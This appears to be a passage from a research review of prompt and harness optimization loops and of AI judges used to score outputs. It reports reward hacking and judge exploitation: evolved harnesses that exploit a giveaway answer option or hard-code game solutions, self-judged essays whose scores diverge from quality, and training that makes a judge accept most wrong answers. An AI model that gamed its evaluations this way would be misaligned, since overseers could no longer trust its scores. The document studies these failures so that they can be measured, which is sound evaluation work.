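| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
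| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

B has the worst average, so a rule based on averages would discard it first. But B is the only candidate that does well on example 4, so its prompt may contain something the others lack. GEPA first selects every candidate that has the top score on at least one example, which excludes C. It then removes D, because A does at least as well on every example and better on two, leaving A and B. A rule that kept the two best averages would have kept A and C, which have similar strengths.

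GEPA picks the next program to rewrite at random, weighting each remaining candidate by the number of examples it leads. A leads three and B leads one, so GEPA picks A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The remaining candidates are called a Pareto front, although the usual definition would also include C, because no other candidate matches or beats it on all four examples.

GEPA runs each candidate only once per example, so some candidates will survive by luck. This mostly just wastes rewrites, because the final choice still depends on the average score. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

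### GEPA's gains and costs

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question. The table shows Qwen3 8B's scores on separate test examples.

| Task | Original | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
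| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

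GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task and GRPO on all but AIME. Almost two thirds of its total gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two search tasks. Its 12-point lead over MIPROv2 on AIME overstates its improvement on the original program, which MIPROv2 made 7 points worse. AIME-2025 also has only 30 questions, each run five times.

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the program plus its scoring. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to score candidates on the selection set. With GPT-4.1 mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points and MIPROv2 raised it by 5.6. The GEPA runs cost $86 across all six tasks, and the MIPROv2 runs cost $76.

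GEPA also gets more information than GRPO and MIPROv2, so the comparison doesn't isolate search strategy. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback names the relevant documents the program hasn't found yet, while the other two learn mainly from scores. TextGrad, another optimizer based on written criticism, received the same kind of feedback as GEPA and gained 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini, so the extra information doesn't explain all of GEPA's lead.

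Much of what GEPA adds seems to be knowledge about the task. Prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimizing for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

### Why some tasks respond and others don't

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, trained a model to write better prompts for Qwen3-4B. Performance improved on IFBench but not on AIME, and GEPA had the same pattern. To explain the difference, they split the variation in prompts' scores into luck and real differences. Suppose *N* prompts each produce *M* answers to one question, and prompt *n* gets it right with probability *pₙ*. The expected variance of the measured scores is

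((*N* − 1)/*N*²) Σ *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)/*M* + (1/*N*) Σ (*pₙ* − *p̄*)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the probabilities. The first term comes from luck in the answers and shrinks as *M* grows. The second comes from real differences between prompts, which are what an optimizer needs to find. On IFBench the real differences were larger than the luck, and on AIME they were smaller.

Adding more AIME questions made the real differences between prompts smaller still, because different prompts did better on different questions and their advantages cancelled out. The researchers therefore trained on only the two questions whose scores varied most from prompt to prompt, and the resulting prompt also helped on other reasoning benchmarks. This is consistent with the case for large selection sets, because on a varied task an accurate average may show only that the candidates are about equally good.

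A bad prompt can still greatly reduce accuracy on such a task. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for instructions that made GPT-5 mini fail at AIME while still describing the task correctly. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model was mostly copying the answer placeholder instead of giving an answer.

Results also depend on the model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimized instructions separately for each of five 2024 models on eight datasets. The models' rankings after optimization were only weakly related to their rankings before it, and some models did worse. The researchers ran each optimization once, so chance may account for some of the changes in ranking.

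### Which edits help

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual edits instead of finished prompts. They collected about 20,000 before-and-after comparisons from runs of DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the prompts on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and a text search identified common kinds of added phrases. Within each group of tasks, Gong and Wen compared edits that increased a feature with edits that didn't, weighting the data so that both sets had similar starting points.

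Four associations survived correction for the number of tests.

| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant content | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 |
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Math | −10.3 |
| Added demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

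Other results suggest that the same kind of edit can help one task and harm another. Edits that added redundant content were associated with a 3.2-point improvement on commonsense questions. Words like "first" and "then" were associated with better results on sequential tasks but worse results on questions that combine several facts. The evidence for these reversals is weaker, because at least one of the two opposing effects in each was not statistically significant after the correction.

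All four corrected results come from the 2,095 DSPy comparisons, and the other 17,708 serve as a rough check. The math result comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, and the models already solved 97% of the math problems on average, which left little room for edits to help. Gong and Wen use word count as a stand-in for redundant content, but the two measures disagree on sequential tasks, where longer prompts correlated with better results and redundant content with worse ones. Because optimizers choose their edits in response to failures, an edit may also correlate with poor results without causing them.

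### Where the gains from evolved harnesses come from

Optimizers that can rewrite the whole harness, including its code, have more ways to raise a score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided such gains into three parts by building two extra harnesses for comparison. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one, for instance by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The other is the evolved harness with any detected shortcuts disabled. If S is the score on the examples used for the search, then

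- overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)
- test-time scaling = S(original with more computation) − S(original)
- remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computation).

The three parts add up to the total gain. In one run, a harness for Qwen3.5-4B gained 51.4 points on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level math. Overfitting accounted for about 40 of those points, and the other two parts for about 6 each.

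Ding and colleagues tested three systems for evolving harnesses (Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE) in 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. The gain was statistically significant in 21. In those, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation another 14%.

In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three systems found this shortcut and wrote it into the harness as code, a skill or an instruction. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Meta-Harness gave the smallest model a 503-line program that won every game used for the search without calling the model. The program contained a table of where 47 kinds of objects are usually found.

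A held-out set may not expose these shortcuts, because it often comes from the same source as the examples used for optimization. The LiveMath test questions contained the same giveaway option, and one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 questions that had it but only 22 of the other 71. The ALFWorld programs also did nearly perfectly on held-out games. Choosing the harness by its score on separate validation examples improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in 6.

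The share of the gain that the audit did not attribute to shortcuts was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix real software bugs, and it was often 100%. This share is an upper limit on real improvement, because the audit can miss shortcuts. In two of the SWE-bench cases where it was 100%, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out bugs.

### Harness evolution against repeated sampling

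Evolving a harness means attempting the same tasks many times, so a fair comparison should give the original harness as many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using AHE to evolve the harness and giving each method five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

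| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

For the results in the right-hand column, the methods could use each task's unit test results. The tests picked the final answer from the five independent attempts, so independent sampling needed only one success in five, an advantage the other methods didn't have. If every method is scored that way, revising the last attempt solves 87.1% of tasks, revising the harness for each task 85.6%, independent sampling 82.0% and the shared harness 79.0%. One of the two simple methods does best under either scoring.

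This comparison doesn't account for the fact that repeated sampling takes five attempts on every future task, while a harness only has to be improved once. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the harnesses were evolved. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a near tie on ALFWorld. At equal budgets, an evolved harness succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 64.2% for both the original harness and a GEPA-style optimizer.

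Harness evolution did much better on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out a game's rules and goals by playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it revised its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness during play. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. These games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and give detailed feedback during play. But each harness was specific to one game, so the result doesn't show that the improvements would carry over to other games.

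*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that do carry over. The method diagnoses failed runs in depth, limits the optimizer to specific kinds of changes and selects harnesses on separate development tasks. It beat the original harness by 9.0 to 10.0 points on three agent benchmarks, including an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and the strongest competing optimizer by 4.4 to 7.4 points. These comparisons don't include repeated sampling, but they make it hard to conclude from Wang and colleagues' flat result that evolved harnesses never generalize. AHE had only five rounds in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a better optimizer or a longer search might have found more.

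### What changes when a judge supplies the score

These experiments score outputs against answer keys, so they can't show how quickly an optimizer learns to exploit a judge. For the same reason, their held-out scores avoid a weakness of the drug-application loop, where the same graders would pass bad summaries on new examples too.

GEPA's results may also depend on feedback that a judge couldn't provide. The HotpotQA answer key shows exactly which documents are missing. A judge without the key would have to infer this, and could lead the optimizer to fix the wrong problem. The LiveMath shortcut appeared even though the answer key was correct. Replacing the key with a judge wouldn't prevent that kind of shortcut, and would add the judge's own mistakes.

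Of these experiments, the left-hand column in the comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a loop without an answer key. The models could use only their own assessments of their attempts, and unit tests measured the results afterwards. GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.3% to 79.2% when it chose what it judged to be the best of five independent attempts, but fell to 69.7% when it rewrote the harness.

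## Experiments that check the judge's scores against a hidden measure

Researchers can check whether a judge's rising scores mean better work by comparing them, after the run, with a measure the loop never uses, such as an answer key or human ratings. In most of these experiments, the loop revises single outputs or retrains a model's weights instead of rewriting a prompt, so the results apply only partly to pipelines that rewrite prompts. But they all test the assumption behind the acceptance rule, that a higher-scoring output is a better one.

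### Essay revision with one model in both roles

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) is among the simplest loops of this kind. One model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it, with the earlier drafts and criticisms kept in its context.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar loop on 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rewrites, the researchers had people with a background in the humanities score every version using the same criteria. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run of the loop.

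With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only the human scores for grammar and punctuation kept improving. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because the judge's scores diverged from the essays' quality without any change to the model's weights. The effect was smaller with GPT-4, and human raters also scored its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

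Much of the problem seems to come from the history the judge and author shared. A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and author saw different numbers of past rounds. A loop that scores every output in a fresh call, as the drug-application loop does, avoids the problem of shared history.

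In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) reviews later research on self-correction and finds too little evidence that a model can correct itself using only its own feedback. When most answers are already right, changing right answers to wrong ones can cancel the gains from fixing mistakes. Methods that also use tool results or test outcomes have an advantage.

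### Table recognition: 748 tables, eight versions each

Kim's own experiment is one of the most thorough checks on a judge inside a loop. The task is to convert a picture of a table into HTML, the markup language of web pages. This is convenient to study because a fixed formula can compare the result with an answer key. The formula, TEDS, treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other:

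TEDS = 1 − (number of edits)/(size of the larger tree).

A perfect copy scores 1. Kim used 476 tables from companies' annual reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from papers, textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes (OmniDocBench).

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the HTML and judged it by comparing it with the picture, giving a score from 0 to 100 and listing errors. It then revised the HTML using that list. Seven revisions produced eight versions of each table, and the code blocked all access to the answer key until the loop had finished.

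On the financial tables, average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, and the first revision caused 44% of the drop. By the end, 42% of these tables scored lower, 12% by more than 0.1, and 24% scored higher. On the mixed documents, the average barely changed because large gains and losses mostly offset each other, with 26% of tables worse and 21% better.

A loop can return any of its versions, not just the last, so Kim also checked whether the judge could pick a good one. The table shows the average change in TEDS from the first version for different ways of choosing.

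| Version chosen | Financial tables | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's favourite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Judge's favourite, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Best available | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed in both datasets, but the judge mostly failed to find them. On the financial tables, skipping the loop and keeping the first version beat every way of using the judge's scores. With ties broken at random, the version the judge scored highest beat a random version by only 0.0005 on the financial tables and 0.003 on the mixed documents. A perfect judge would have raised this margin, which is the generation-verification gap for the task, to 0.033 and 0.023.

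The rule for ties matters so much because the judge often gave the same score to two different versions of a table. It did so 49.1% of the time on the financial tables and 37.5% on the mixed documents. Many of the tied versions differed substantially in quality. The financial tables tended to get worse with each revision, so choosing the earliest tied version helps even if the scores are uninformative. A permutation test could not distinguish the judge's choices on those tables from choices based on uninformative scores.

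### Other judges, and other ways of using them

Kim then tried four more judge configurations on the stored versions of the financial tables. One used the same Gemini model with a stricter prompt, and the others used different models. For pairs of versions that the judge scored differently, the fourth column shows how often the better version got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. In the last column, ties go to the earliest version.

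| Judge | Tables | Tied pairs | Right when not tied | Change from first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 476 | 49% | 62% | −0.006 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 476 | 50% | 65% | −0.003 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 143 | 6% | 55% | −0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 13% | 46% | −0.010 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 | 33% | 58% | −0.005 |

The two GPT models used a wider range of scores and gave tied scores much less often, but their rankings were no more accurate. None of the three judges from other model families did significantly better than random choice. With only 75 tables, the tests of the two strongest models could have missed a modest advantage, so they are weak evidence that stronger judges are useless for this task. They do suggest that finer scores aren't enough to make a judge's rankings more accurate.

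The scores were also hard to reproduce. When the original judge scored the same versions three times, all three scores agreed in 69% of cases, and the same versions ranked highest each time for only 41% of tables. When asked to compare versions in pairs, the judge did worse than random choice on the financial tables and slightly better than random choice on the mixed documents.

A stricter acceptance rule helped on one dataset. Kim simulated a rule that replaces the current version only if a later one scores at least 20 points higher. On the mixed documents, this raised average TEDS by 0.012, almost half the possible gain. On the financial tables, no margin helped, and margins of 60 points or more rejected every revision. Kim chose the 20-point margin after seeing the results, so the gain needs confirmation on new tables.

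### What damaged the tables

Bad advice from the judge looked like the obvious cause. In one financial table, the first version correctly put a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge complained that this obscured the hierarchy, and the revision turned the label into a header spanning the table. Of 48 complaints Kim examined, 28 contradicted the answer key and only 12 were fully correct.

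But removing the judge's list of errors didn't help. Kim reran the loop with only a general request to improve the table. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, the average loss was 0.012 with or without the list. The model made fewer changes without the list, but the request to improve the table still led it to rewrite correct structure into its default form.

An instruction to preserve the structure unless the picture clearly showed an error reduced the damage. Kim compared revision with and without this instruction, starting from the same first versions and giving no feedback. The instruction cut the share of financial tables losing more than 0.1 from 3.6% to 0.8%. On the mixed documents, the share fell from 2.2% to 0.7%, but so few tables were affected that the difference could be chance. The instruction didn't reliably improve average quality. In a smaller test that kept the judge's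 feedback in the prompt, it gave no clear protection on the financial tables.

These comparisons are more convincing than the average loss, which was close to zero in some later reruns without the instruction. TEDS is also an imperfect measure of quality because it gives higher scores to tables that follow the dataset's conventions, and a reader might find a full-width header just as useful. But a developer whose software relies on those conventions would have received worse tables from the loop, even though its judge often reported no errors.

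### Why agreement on average is not enough

Developers often validate a judge by checking whether its scores correlate with human ratings over a large set of outputs. A judge can pass this test and still be unable to choose between two versions of the same output. Suppose three answers to an easy question deserve 90, 88 and 86, and three answers to a hard one deserve 50, 48 and 46. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question 88 and every answer to the hard one 48 has a correlation above 0.99 with the true scores. But because it scores all the answers to a question the same, its choice among them is random.

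*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores with reference quality scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Over all answers, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's average from its answers' scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

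To measure what this costs, Landesberg uses the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice)/(best choice − random choice),

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. Recovery was 21%. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. By the same formula, and with ties going to the earliest version, Kim's judge recovered 24% of the possible gain on the financial tables and 19% on the mixed documents. Recovery can be positive even when the loop does harm, because it compares the judge with random choice and not with the first version.

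Comparing answers directly can reveal differences that separate scores hide, but it isn't always better. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Some pairs were easy to judge because 500 included an answer from a model told to be unhelpful. Landesberg also ran smaller tests in which the judge compared all pairs among four answers. In those tests, recovery was lower with pairwise comparison than with separate scores: 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts.

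On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery with separate scores also varied by judge, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. For all five judges compared, the correlation was higher over all answers than within prompts.

A loop that rewrites prompts has an advantage over one that picks among versions of a single output because it averages the judge's scores over many examples. Even if the signal on each example is weak, the average can show reliably which of two prompts is better, as long as the signal is unbiased. Running both prompts on the same examples also cancels out differences in difficulty.

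### Errors that become more convincing

The judge's scores in the table experiment were mostly uninformative, and optimizing against a judge for longer can make its scores misleading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained the model's weights to favour answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on new problems had risen from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so almost four fifths of the answers it accepted were wrong.

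The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. Using the judge as the reward therefore caused the rise from 65% to 91%, although the judge's weakness existed before training.

The accuracy was low on purpose. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which left plenty of wrong answers for it to make convincing. If *a* is the task model's accuracy, and the judge accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

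pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*) ≤ 1 − *a*.

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step and got 76 to 88% right, the judge overstated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. A stronger task model leaves less room for this error, but only on tasks where the model makes few mistakes, and people have less reason to build a loop for those tasks.

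Larger judges didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let 55% through, because the judges tended to accept the same mistakes. Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much either, and it still accepted 72%. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate cut the rate to 1.2%, because a judge that commits to an answer first accepts a wrong one mainly when it makes the same mistake itself.

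This fix requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be compared exactly. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems on its own. On programming problems, committing first made a small judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method doesn't transfer directly to summaries or essays, where two good outputs can be very different.

Zhou found the same inflation without any training, so the result is more relevant to loops with fixed weights. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and chose the one it judged best. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate on hidden unit tests by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the best-looking of 16. The true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, so generating more programs mostly turned up ones that the judge wrongly passed.

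In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on similar math problems against judges of different sizes and families. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations, although the judges accepted more answers in every case where Wang recorded their acceptance rate. One accepted answer correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training on the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5 points but did not detectably improve the smaller one's, so the judge can't explain every flat result.

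Better judges limited the harm. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter judge, while the judge came to accept everything, but accuracy ended where it started with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

Using the same model as author and judge raises a further concern, known as self-preference. The simplest way to measure it is to compare the scores a judge gives its own outputs with the scores it gives those of other models. But a judge may prefer its own outputs because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations with a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the true quality:

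self-preference = judge's score for its own outputs − gold score for those outputs.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 and a rival's 7.5, while the gold scores are 8.2 and 7.5. Comparing only the judge's scores would suggest a bias of 1 point, but 0.7 of that is a real difference in quality and only 0.3 is self-preference. The result depends on where the gold scores come from. Some studies use human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses gold labels from models that neither wrote nor judged the answers. This method can miss biases the models have in common, since even strong models share errors. The paper also cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models recognize their own outputs, and that those better at recognizing them favour them more.

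In a prompt-rewriting loop, one task model usually produces the outputs of both the old and the new prompt. If that model is also the judge and gives its own work a constant bonus, the bonus cancels out when the two prompts are compared. But a rewrite can still raise its score by moving the outputs closer to the judge's habits, as the rewritten skills in Chen's experiment moved toward what the model would have written on its own. A judge from another model family can help only if its habits are different. Kim's outside judges did no better at ranking the tables, so self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

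### Position, length and wording

Judges that compare two outputs may favour one because of the order in which they see them. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. In Kim's pairwise test, reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of comparisons between different versions of the financial tables and in 30% of those for the mixed documents.

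If a judge's position bias is strong enough, judging each pair in both orders mostly produces ties. *Reels-RSI* (2026), which describes a loop that improves code for explainer videos, reports a judge that strongly favoured the video it saw second, so each side won the votes in which its video came second. The loop now counts only wins by the video shown first. The next round still ended in a 2–2 tie on held-out topics, and a person rejected the change.

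Length and tone also affect judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that both people and models are swayed more by them when they compare two answers than when they score one, although answers written to fool the judge can manipulate single scores more easily. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production case in which copying a judge's favoured vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23% to 80% without making the results more precise.

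Checking for longer outputs won't reliably catch inflated judge scores. In Zhou's math experiment with Qwen, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average after training. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same inflation, but their outputs became longer.

### Where judging inside the loop helped

An imperfect judge can still support real improvement. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, retrained a robot-arm controller on attempts that an automatic classifier had labelled successful. The classifier made serious mistakes, accepting 65 of 196 failures in one round. Still, the controllers it selected raised the true success rate by an average of 21 percentage points over the starting controllers. This was about as much as the 18-point gain from selecting controllers with a measure hidden from the loop. When the arm started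 from new positions, the gains fell to 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the hidden measure.

The same researchers also tested driving systems, and there a more accurate judge would not have been enough. They split the difference between the reported gain and the gain on the hidden test into two parts:

reported gain − hidden gain = judge error + transfer gap.

The transfer gap is real improvement on the loop's own examples that doesn't carry over to new conditions. A perfect judge limited to those examples would have accepted 8 of the 15 retrained driving systems that did worse in an unfamiliar city.

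A judge can also improve during a loop. *J-Zero* (2026) retrains a judge alongside the model it supervises, and the judge's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came from the hardest comparisons, where accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

Kim's experiment is the clearest success among loops with fixed weights. On 100 financial tables, Kim kept Gemini as the judge and changed the model that wrote and revised the HTML. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with the lowest score of the six models, 0.57, and gained 0.09, while Kimi K2.6 started with the highest, 0.86, and lost 0.06. The judge also picked Haiku's better versions more reliably than chance, whichever way Kim broke ties. Across the six models, the loop tended to help more where the best available version was much better than the first. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent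 with weaker first drafts containing more errors that a judge can correctly identify.

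## Experiments that revise the judge

If a judge's mistakes limit what a loop can achieve, improving the judge while the loop runs could raise that limit. J-Zero did this by retraining the judge's weights, while other designs rewrite only the judge's prompt. Either way, the revised judge may be more lenient or more consistent without being more accurate.

### One model that answers, judges and compares its judgments

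In Self-Rewarding, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model answers prompts, scores its own answers, and trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The retrained model then repeats the process, but the gains level off after a few rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) hypothesizes that this happens because the training improves the model's answers but not its judging, so the judge soon stops providing useful feedback or the model learns to exploit it.

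Meta-Rewarding therefore adds a third role, in which the same model acts as a meta-judge of its own judgments. Each round works like this:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges each answer 11 times against a fixed five-point rubric, and the average becomes the answer's score.
3. For each prompt, a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair for training the model to answer.
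4. For each prompt, the meta-judge looks at the answer whose 11 scores varied most. It compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picks the more accurate one.
5. A rating system turns these comparisons into a ranking. The top and bottom judgments form a preference pair for training the model to judge.
6. The model trains on both kinds of pair, which makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.

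Step 4 corrects for position bias. If 60% of wins go to the judgment shown first, a win in first position counts for 0.4 and a win in second position for 0.6.

Judges tend to favour long answers, so the answers would grow longer every round if the model always trained on the highest scorer. Step 3 prevents this by treating similar scores as equal. With a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

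(1 − ρ)·S_max + ρ·S_min,

where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt. The rejected answer is the longest one within the same distance of the lowest score. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the model learns to prefer the shortest answer that scored at least 4.2 over the longest that scored at most 3.8. The average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters over the whole run. Without length control in the last round, it would have reached 2,212.

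### How much the meta-judge added

The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers that people had ranked, to give it some skill at judging. They then ran four rounds of Meta-Rewarding and, for comparison, four rounds of Self-Rewarding with length control. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard.

| | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
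|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| After initial judge training | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Meta-Rewarding raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.9% to 39.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 20.6% to 29.1%. GPT-4 models score the answers on both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a shift toward what GPT-4 favours.

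Self-Rewarding with length control, which has no meta-judge, reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval, achieving about three quarters of the gain seen with the meta-judge. Most of the remaining difference between the two methods appeared in round 4. On Arena-Hard, their final scores differed by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points for each score.

It is also doubtful that the judge improved much. The researchers tested how often it agreed with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers by the original model, all pairs on which GPT-4 had a clear preference. Agreement was 56.0% for the original model and 57.4% after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs. In a second test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. Meta-Rewarding was clearly ahead of the comparison method after two rounds, with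 61.6% agreement against 54.9%, but after four rounds the two were level at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, then slipped in later rounds.

Meanwhile, the meta-judge became badly biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, it chose the judgment shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Training on these choices made the judge more lenient. Its average score for answers by the original model, which had not changed, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that position bias prevented further improvement in the third.

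### Rewriting the rubric during training

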